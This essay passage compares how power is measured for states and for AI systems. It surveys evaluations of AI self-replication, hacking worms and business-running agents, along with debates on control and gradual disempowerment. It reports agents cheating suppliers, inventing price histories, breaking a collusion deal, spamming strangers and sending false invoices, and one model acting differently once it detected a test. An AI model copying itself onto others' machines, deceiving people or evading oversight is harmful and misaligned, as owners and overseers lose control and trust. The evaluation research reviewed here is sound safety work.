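Guzzini (2010) explains in *Power analysis* that realists, who explain international politics by states' pursuit of power and security, have often treated power as economists treat money. Money is fungible, meaning it can be exchanged for almost anything, and prices allow the values of a shipyard and a wheat field to be added together. Raymond Aron objected that states have nothing similar. A government cannot sell three tank divisions on a market and buy a favourable vote at the United Nations. Realists reply that diplomats have repeatedly agreed on who is stronger. Guzzini answers that such an agreement is a convention, which lasts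 only as long as people accept it.

The capability index averages the six shares, so it gives 1 per cent of the world's steel the same weight as 1 per cent of the world's soldiers. Nobody derived these equal weights from observing states, and the success of the DOE score suggests that they are bad ones.

Lukes uses the American defeat in Vietnam to argue against equating weapons with power. Some scholars called the defeat a conversion failure, meaning that the United States had been strong enough to win but had lacked the will to use its strength. Guzzini objects that scholars can say this after any defeat, so no result could count against the original estimate of who was stronger. The objection is fair when the defeat is the only evidence of weak will, but it would not apply to someone who had measured will or skill beforehand and predicted the defeat from it.

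Baldwin instead questions whether the resources were the right ones for that contest. He compares the United States to someone with a great bridge hand who is playing poker. On this view, any claim about power has to specify its scope (what the agent can get others to do), its domain (which others) and the circumstances. Guzzini gives the example of a gun. If the holder can only threaten to shoot, the gun gives no power over someone who wants to die, so whether it is a power resource depends on what the other person values.

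Guzzini notes that if one has to study each relationship separately, the analysis may become too narrow to predict anything. Robert Keohane, another critic of the realist view, kept some ability to predict by basing his explanation less on power and more on states' expectations, values and conventions.

The statistical results suggest that Baldwin's approach need not require a separate study of what each government valued. Carroll and Kenkel's score has a fairly definite scope (prevailing in a militarised dispute) and a definite domain (other states). Within those limits, it helps predict outcomes across many different pairs of countries. But that is no reason to expect the same combination of soldiers, steel and energy to predict who will do well in trade talks, let alone who could persuade a hosting company to keep an account open.

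Some resources are also useful in more kinds of contests than others. An aircraft carrier is of little use in a lawsuit, while money can pay for lawyers or fuel. Acquiring money would therefore be stronger evidence that an AI system had some general power than acquiring, say, control of a single factory's robots.

### The disputes that never happen

These records can mislead about power because they include only disputes in which a state threatened or used force. A weak state that expects to lose will often give in before then, so the stronger state gets what it wants without a recorded dispute.

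Suppose 100 quarrels arise between states. In 80 of them, one side has so many more resources that it would win any fight, so the weaker side gives way at once and no dispute is recorded. In the other 20, the sides are closely matched, and the one with slightly more resources wins half the time. Someone who always picked the side with more resources to win would be right in 90 of the 100 quarrels but in only 10 of the 20 recorded disputes, which is no better than chance.

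The capability ratio's poor record is therefore compatible with resources being a good guide to power. If both governments could predict the result of a war from their capabilities, they would have good reason to settle on terms that reflect that result and avoid fighting. States may therefore need to fight least often when their advantage is clearest. Weak states that do fight are also an unusual group. They may be more determined than most, expect help, or know something about their own forces that the enemy does not.

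This defence of resource counts has limits. The DOE score did much better than the capability ratio on the same kind of disputes, so the choice of cases cannot fully explain the ratio's failure. Nobody has a list of all the quarrels that ended quietly, so it is hard to say how well the ratio predicts their outcomes. The comparison between measures is more reliable than any estimate of how well resources predict power in general, though it too could change if the quiet quarrels were included.

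### From states to AI systems

Adding up the resources of several countries is a good measure of their joint power only if they use those resources together, and allies often don't. According to *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, a study of how countries fight and bargain in groups, a coalition's effective power depends on its members' effort as well as their capabilities. Members leave work to one another and compete among themselves, so the coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power.

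Copies of an AI system might work together better than allies do. If they all wanted the same result and did not care which of them achieved it, none would have a reason to leave the work to the others, and adding up their resources would be less misleading than it is for a coalition. But identical copies need not want the same result. If each wants to keep itself running, two copies on a server with room for one are rivals. Copies may also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest, whereas an army that defeats one member of an alliance still has to find a way to defeat the next.

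AI systems can also multiply far faster than people. A country that wants twice as many soldiers has to recruit and train them, and its population limits how many it can recruit. An AI system with enough computing capacity could double its number of copies in minutes. No state in the two centuries of data has grown nearly that fast, so we cannot infer from the data whether the system's power would grow in proportion to the number of copies or level off after the first few.

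The best measure for states came from a long record of disputes with known outcomes. Carroll and Kenkel could estimate from that record how much steel or energy should count because states with different amounts of both had repeatedly fought or threatened each other. Weighing an AI system's money against its computing power in the same way would require a similar record of AI systems trying to get their way against people who resisted them.

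## Tests of whether AI systems can obtain money, computing and copies

For AI systems, the closest equivalent to the long record of disputes between states comes from capability tests, which measure what a system can do when asked. Researchers give a system a goal, such as copying itself to another computer, and see how far it gets. The systems in these tests are language models, which by themselves only produce text, so researchers add a program called a harness that runs the commands the model writes and shows it the results. The model and harness together make up an agent.

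Copying a language model means copying its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and running them on a computer with enough memory. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. Such a model can't copy itself unless it steals its own weights, which limits what several of the tests can show.

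### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals (now METR) gave the feared combination of abilities its usual name, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). ARA covers acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new challenges "in the wild".

Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks that a system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) should be able to do. The agents completed only the easiest, such as finding a password in a collection of files, and made some progress on the others. The harder tasks included phishing, or tricking someone into giving away their login details. The researchers warned that these failures did not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

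The definition combines abilities that need not go together. A system might earn plenty of money but be unable to move its weights, or copy itself easily but never earn enough to rent a server. A verdict of "not capable of ARA" doesn't show which ability is missing or how soon a better model might have it.

### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, tests the parts of self-replication one at a time. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the computers that hold them, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The agents deal with simulated services instead of real companies.

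The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would score slightly above 50 per cent. This measure is relevant for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but misleading for one whose first failed attempt would alert the people guarding the computer.

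AISI found that the models consistently did well at obtaining computing, for example by finding their way around a cloud provider's controls, but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. One of the harder tests, Recursive Replication, requires an agent to copy itself to another machine in a network, and the copy must then do the same. Black and colleagues also found that the models had trouble with the identity checks that banks and other companies use on new customers.

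AISI does not claim that a model able to complete every component could complete the whole task. If a system had an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would get through all four only 41 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per stage, it would succeed 6 per cent of the time. Allowing two attempts at each stage would raise that 6 per cent to 32 per cent, so the overall chance of success depends heavily on whether the system can try again after a failure.

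Black and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 includes RepliBench results from the third quarter of that year. AISI found that several of the abilities needed for self-replication were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". The tests took place only in such environments, so they could hardly have shown improvement elsewhere. On a broader measure of autonomy, AISI found that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023.

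### A copy that works on its own

Pan, Dai and colleagues tested the copying process from beginning to end in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They counted an attempt as successful only if the system created a running copy of itself that was separate from the original and could do everything the original could. The copy had to respond to new messages and keep working if the original stopped. Installing a different model didn't count, because that model might be unable to make further copies.

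Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether 32 models could copy themselves to another machine. They chose mainly open-weight models because a "copy" of a closed model would still depend on the company's server. Each model had ten trials and no instructions on how to copy itself. It had to identify its components, transfer its weights and harness to the target machine, install any missing software, and start the copy.

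Eleven of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (roughly, its weights) to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. Each rate is very rough because it comes from only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. But the larger models did better on the whole, and even one success by a model that runs on a personal computer shows that such a model can do it.

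The first milestone in this test is "resource acquisition", which meant logging in to the target machine and finding out what software it lacked. The researchers had already given the system access to that machine, an isolated environment on their own equipment. So the test measures what a system can do with computing set aside for it, and provides very little evidence about whether it could get any itself. It does cover some of the adaptation in ARA, because Pan and colleagues also tried target machines with missing tools, restricted network access or too little disk space, and saw some successful copies.

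OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of this process, and the models could do only a few. Pan and colleagues succeeded with models that ranked well below those on general benchmarks. They point out that the companies had not published enough about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests. A model that fails with one harness may succeed with another, so failing a capability test is weaker evidence of what a model can do than passing one.

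### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an agent without that head start in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave it a single instruction to break into another machine, obtain its login details, and set up a complete working model and harness there. The target ran a web application with one planted flaw of a common type and had no other defences. They tracked each run through eight milestones, from finding the application to producing a copy that answered requests, and counted a run as successful only if it reached the last.

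| Model | Runs (without refusals / all) | Working copies | Share of runs without refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 / 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 / 40 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 47 / 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 / 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 / 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 / 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

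Air and colleagues leave refusals out of the rates they report, which makes the rates much higher for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. It produced a working copy in a third of the remaining runs, but in only 15 per cent of all runs. Leaving out refusals is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do, especially as a person with their own model can reword the request until the model complies. Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the prompt.

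The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying themselves. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which it broke into a machine and got another company's model working there. By Pan and colleagues' criterion, none of the Claude or GPT runs was self-replication. The Qwen runs in the table are better examples of it, since those models transferred their own weights. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do when they catch up.

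Breaking in was often easier than copying. Qwen3.6-35B, which is not in the table, gained full control of the target in 81 per cent of its 31 runs but produced a working copy in only 13 per cent. Qwen3.5-122B failed most often just after the break-in, when it handed the copying to a second agent that could not find the model's files. A slightly more careful model might avoid such mundane mistakes. Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4, which had succeeded 6 per cent of the time.

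That improvement impressed outside experts more than the break-ins did. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes one of them, Casanova-Mazet, as saying "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". But the experts interviewed also thought it was too soon to panic.

Air and colleagues then tested whether copies could make copies. They saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had succeeded and pointed each new copy at another target with a different flaw. The copies succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts in the second round and 6 per cent in the third. Even at 6 per cent, the number of copies could grow if each made more than one other, on average, before somebody removed it, which would take about 17 attempts against targets as weak as these.

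The researchers also ran one chain outside the laboratory setup, on machines from commercial providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Starting from a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there, and its copies did the same on the third and fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. They had supplied the machines, planted a flaw in each target and arranged for each copy to find the next target. One successful chain shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often it would.

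While models got better at autonomous replication, companies gave it less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### Seven days on a test network

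A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next without human help. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed set of weaknesses, so repairing those weaknesses stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and planted common real-world weaknesses on each. In 15 runs of seven days, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations. The worm also read published warnings about three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended,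 and exploited them.

These copies were less independent than those Pan and colleagues required. Only machines with a suitable graphics chip could run the model. On other machines, the worm installed only its harness, which sent questions to a model running elsewhere and could do little if it lost contact. But several machines could run the model, so removing any one of them would not have stopped the spread.

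Much of the result is due to the harness. Guan and colleagues argue that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked technical knowledge, and that they already made decisions well enough. The harness supplied the missing knowledge as the model needed it and kept track of what the model had already tried. This supports the suspicion that earlier tests underestimated small models, but the model relied on a program that people had carefully designed for this purpose. A model on its own would have to find or write a similar program.

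A network built only for a test has no staff who depend on it. In a real company, someone would probably notice within a week if a worm had taken over most of the machines. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately did not teach the worm to hide, which a criminal would be willing to do.

### Fifteen television boxes

Large models need data centres, where their owners can find them and switch them off. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) investigates whether smaller models could spread among cheap household devices instead. Both authors work at Anthropic, which published the results on 12 October 2026.

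In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes.

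Zhou and Freeman tested spreading on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, rather than on the television boxes, and did not use the Gemma model. They cut the machines off from the internet and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself over and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. None of the other open-weight models completed the process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

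Nolan reports that when each copy of a small model left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later generations.

Zhou and Freeman admit to large simplifications. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the results are an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Saxton (2026) quotes their summary in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

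Zhou and Freeman's warning that small models may be months away from spreading in this way therefore rests on a forecast, which they call a rough estimate. If small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one device would become a million in two months, if nobody intervened and there were enough vulnerable devices to infect.

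Saxton tested a model small enough for a single cheap device, a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of the television boxes. It wrote about 13 tokens per second, more than thirty times as fast as the larger model on 15 boxes. It was told that it could control three devices and must refuse requests for any others, but it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. A model like that would probably be bad at breaking into other computers.

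### How realistic the tests are

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the Anthropic study's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software started the programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections.

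Some of these complaints are stronger than others. A capability test is meant to measure what a system can do when told, so it is no objection that someone told the model to spread. It would be a fair objection to the claim that the results show models are inclined to spread on their own. The instruction is also realistic, since people release worms deliberately and would certainly tell a model to spread.

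The open port is a more serious limitation. The experiment doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could have got into a device with a password. Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues found that models could carry out break-ins, but these researchers also planted the weaknesses. None of these tests measures how many machines on the real internet a given model could get into, and without that number it is hard to say how fast it would spread.

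There is some reason to think the number of vulnerable machines is not tiny. Guan and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, even though a repair for the weakness it used had been available for months. Many people and organisations do not install repairs promptly. A model that could exploit many different weaknesses would have more machines to choose from than WannaCry, which relied on a fixed set.

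Kurtzer's strongest point is that the experiment did not show self-replication. The model that directed the copying stayed on its server, and unplugging that server would have stopped the whole process, so the copies were not separate by Pan and colleagues' criterion. However, Zhou and Freeman claimed only that a self-replicating system may be possible soon, not that they had built one. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick read the study in roughly this way, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. The best way to dispute Zhou and Freeman's claim is to question their assumption that small models will keep improving at the same rate.

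Tests that are simplified to make success easier are most informative when a system fails them, because an agent that cannot copy itself to an open machine will not manage it on a locked one. For that reason, the 2023 results were fairly reassuring, at least about the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested. Models now pass many of the easy tests, so researchers need harder ones to learn how much further the models could get.

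Harder tests would include defenders who notice the intrusion and respond, machines that nobody has prepared, and bills that the agent must pay. Obtaining money has received the least attention. In the four studies that tested copying from beginning to end, the researchers paid for the machines, and the agents never had to earn anything. An agent could steal computing instead of paying for it, but would lose it whenever an owner noticed. RepliBench does test whether agents can obtain resources, honestly or otherwise, but its companies are simulated and cannot report a crime to the police.

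### What each test counts as success

The same word, "replication", covers quite different achievements in these studies. The table shows which achievements each test required or measured.

| Test | Money | Computing | A running copy | Survival over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Only skills that would help | Only skills that would help | Only skills that would help | No |
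| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, with simulated services | Yes, with simulated services | Yes, in separate tasks | Yes, in separate tasks |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | No | No, the researchers gave access | Yes, and it must work without the original | Not in the main test |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes, by breaking into a machine with a planted flaw | Yes, but closed models installed a different model | No |
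| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes, by breaking into machines with planted flaws | Yes, but some copies relied on a model running elsewhere | Partly, over seven days on a test network |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | No | Yes, on imitation devices that required no login | Yes, but a separate server directed the copying | No |

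## Whether the tests measure power

A model that passed every copying test so far would have a working copy of itself on someone else's computer. Whether the copy makes the model more powerful depends on what the model can now achieve that it could not achieve before, which the tests do not measure.

### From a server to an outcome

Suppose an AI system wants to stop a town council from closing the data centre it runs on, so it breaks into a company's server. The server will help only if several other things go right.

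| What the system has to do | How it could fail | Which tests cover this |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the server | The server has a good password | Most copying tests, but with planted flaws or no password |
| Keep it | The company notices and cuts the system off | RepliBench in separate tasks, and Guan and colleagues over seven days without defenders |
| Run on it | The server has too little memory | Most copying tests, usually on suitable machines |
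| Use it with skill | The system writes letters that bore the councillors | Tests in which agents run businesses |
| Prevail when people respond | The councillors find out who wrote the letters | A few of the business tests, at low stakes |

Conversion, which Sen illustrated with the bicycle, includes both running on the server and using it with skill. Test designers often handle the first part themselves. Live in the Future, a website that discussed Palisade's hacking test, points out that the target machines had chips able to run a model, and that the harness carried out the agents' commands without a human checking them. On the real internet, an agent would have to find out for itself which machines were useful.

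The steps also interfere with each other. A system can probably keep a stolen server for a long time by leaving it idle, but then it gains nothing from the server. Sending out thousands of letters gives the company's technicians more to notice and the councillors something to investigate. A system that does well at each step under the best conditions for that step may therefore do badly when it has to do them all at once.

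### One copy on fifteen boxes

A count of copies can leave out large differences in speed. In Anthropic's experiment with television boxes, 15 boxes together ran one copy of a model at 0.39 tokens per second, so they could produce about 33,700 tokens a day. A server running a model at 50 tokens per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, would produce about 4.3 million a day, or 128 times as many.

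| | 15 boxes | One server |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens per hour | 1,400 | 180,000 |
| Tokens per day | 33,700 | 4.3 million |
| Time to produce 60 million tokens | Nearly 5 years | 2 weeks |

The last row matters because a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens when it runs a vending machine for one simulated year in a test by the company Andon Labs. Producing that many tokens on the boxes would take five to eight years.

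About 1,900 boxes, in 128 groups of 15, would produce as many tokens as the server. If the number of groups doubled every three days, one group would become 128 in three weeks. But 128 slow copies can replace a fast one only if the work divides into separate pieces. They could write to 128 people at once, for example, but each would still be very slow to reply. None could hold a telephone conversation with a bank clerk, or keep up with a technician who was closing off their access.

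The boxes would be harder to shut down than the server. Zhou and Freeman note that a model spread across household devices would have no central point to switch off. The server is easier to use, but a model could also lose access to it more easily, and neither a count of copies nor a count of tokens reflects both differences.

Counting tokens also ignores their quality. The small model that Saxton tested on a home computer would write about 1.1 million tokens a day, but it tried to switch on a light that did not exist. Saxton also had a better model, four times the size, ready to run, but it was no use on that machine because it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had 3 to spare.

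### Making money in a simulation

Tests in which AI agents run businesses come closer to measuring what an agent can do with a resource. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It looks for suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays a daily fee of $2, and the test ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

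Every model starts with the same $500, so differences between their final balances come from skill and luck. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 results with an average of $15,515 over five runs. That was nearly twice the $8,314 average of GLM-5.2, the model that spread to all eight imitation devices in Anthropic's test. According to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

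These scores can also underestimate a model. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model realised that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap and placed such small orders that it missed out on wholesale prices. It was partly right, since the designers had arranged for suppliers to fail. But it ran the shop less well because it treated everyone it dealt with as part of an exam, and it might do better if it thought the business was real.

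Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents operate machines at the same location. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models, each alone and then competing with the other two.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
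| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three made less money with rivals nearby, as we would expect from Dowding's account of relational resources, but their earnings fell by different amounts. Grok 4.7 made more than Claude Opus 5.5 when each played alone, but slightly less in competition. That $164 gap could easily be luck, since there were only four competitive games, but the model that does best alone won't necessarily do best against opponents.

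The agents could have earned more if they had all kept prices high. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. This is the collective action problem again, and another reason not to treat the combined holdings of several AI systems as the power of a single agent.

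Some of the simulated profits also came from cheating. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories when bargaining. A real supplier could sue, demand payment in advance or warn other suppliers. The profit from such tricks therefore depends on how realistically the simulated suppliers react.

### Making money from real people

Agents have done much worse when they have tried to make money outside a simulation. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing.

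Other people's reactions explain part of this. One agent, running the model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done, and the researchers voided them. Another agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an internet forum and sent them so much spam that one user complained publicly. Each agent had a working email account, which is a resource, but the way it used the account made it less useful.

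The agents would also have gone bankrupt if they had paid their own running costs. Together they started with $2,100 and spent about $360 of it on purchases, but the model providers charged about $2,800 to run the models.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents had to come up with a business as well as run it. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Three models (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon) each ran five businesses, starting on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to deliver within 24 hours.

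All 15 businesses lost money. The agents made 12 sales, worth $826 in total, and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest bank balance because it hardly did anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and turned away paying customers because it read the rule about delivery too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 sold permit reports to builders and printed programmes for funerals, but spent more on advertising than it earned. GPT-6.2 Astra was the only model that never persuaded anyone to buy anything, so the bank balances alone don't show which model was best at business.

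A loss after three days is weak evidence of whether a business will ever succeed, and few human founders would have made a profit by then. The comparison with the simulation is still useful because the real businesses had to find their customers, whereas customers in Vending-Bench come to the machine and buy according to a formula based on price, weather and season. All 12 real sales came through Google advertisements. About 1.7 per cent of people who clicked on Claude Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Andon Labs concluded that these models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own, but are getting close.

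### Customers who try to cheat

The best evidence about people who resist an agent comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). It describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop that sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost. Andon Labs was its wholesaler in that phase, though Anthropic did not make this clear to the model.

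For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The shop then rarely had a losing week. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer, instead of making promises without checking. So the shop's success depended on the procedures and software around the model as well as on the model and its money.

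Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave more refunds and store credit. Anthropic thinks the two agents had many of the same blind spots because they shared an underlying model, in which case adding a second copy of a system does little to correct the first copy's bad judgement.

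Staff kept finding ways to exploit the shop. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system too. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering things like a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

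These models are now old, and a current one might see through many of the tricks. But Project Vend tested its agent, Claudius, against people who had different goals from it and kept changing their methods, which the copying tests don't do. Customers often outwitted Claudius even though it had stock, money and a monopoly on the office fridge.

Claudius also needed people for things that a human shopkeeper can do alone. Staff delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a human before it could buy anything. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that $10 was below California's minimum wage. An agent can employ people only if others accept its authority to hire, as with Menge's boss and the unhelpful guards.

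### Power without owning anything

An agent can also have power without acquiring any resources, if the owners of those resources let it use them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The agents helped to write code, make sales and process contracts. They did this work without taking or owning any resources.

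This access gives the agents some power to affect what the company does, but only as long as the company allows it. Whether the company can easily withdraw permission depends partly on whether anyone notices a reason to. Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees respond by building tools to keep track of the agents. An agent that deliberately made a bad choice might go unnoticed because nobody had time to look. Discussing a 2026 report by METR, Wiblin considers why a model might start a rogue deployment inside an AI company.

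Persuasion could also let a system avoid the obstacles in the copying tests. A system that fails every hacking test might still obtain computing by convincing an employee to rent a server for it, and the employee will pass any identity check that the hosting company requires. The sales figures from the real businesses suggest that current models are not especially good at persuading strangers to spend money, but a colleague who already trusts an agent is much easier to persuade than a stranger looking at an advertisement.

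An agent can also gain power by making others depend on it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a competitive game in which Claude Fable 5 planned to sell supplies to a rival and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The aim was to dictate the rival's prices without owning the rival's machine. In Levinstein and Rushing's terms, this would be resource control power, since Fable 5 could withhold what the rival needed. The plan would work only if the rival could not easily find another supplier.

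There is disagreement about whether people will become dependent on AI in a similar way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should worry more about AI systems' power than their intelligence, and that people can limit this power even as the systems improve. They recommend measures such as auditing, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs, and expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. The employees who build tools for watching their agents already seem to be doing some of that work.

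Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI systems do more of the work, that need weakens, and ordinary people could lose influence without any AI system breaking a rule or seizing anything.

The two views differ mainly over whether people would still be able and willing to take tasks back from AI systems. A company can cancel an agent's access in a minute. If the agent handles all of its contracts and nobody else remembers how, the company can still cancel, but it would have no one who knows how to do the work. Competition makes cancelling even harder, because a company that goes back to human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods would help most if companies adopted them before becoming dependent on AI systems.

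Tests of a single system cannot detect power that comes from people depending on it. A mediocre model that ran the payroll of every hospital in a country would be harder to switch off than a model that was brilliant at hacking but had only one stolen server, and the mediocre model might fail every task in RepliBench.

### Replication and power-seeking in safety rules

Some safety rules treat replication and power-seeking as separate dangers. In a 2024 statement from Beijing, a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists proposed several red lines that no AI system should cross. The one on replication is that a system should not be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, and the one on power-seeking is that it should not act to increase its power and influence unduly. The first restricts a system's abilities and the second its conduct. The statement has no separate red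 line for acquiring resources.

A capability test can show that a system is over the line on replication, which concerns what the system can do, but not that it is over the line on power-seeking. A system that copies itself when told to is following instructions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) links the two more closely, listing both self-replication and power-seeking as possible sources of a loss of human control.

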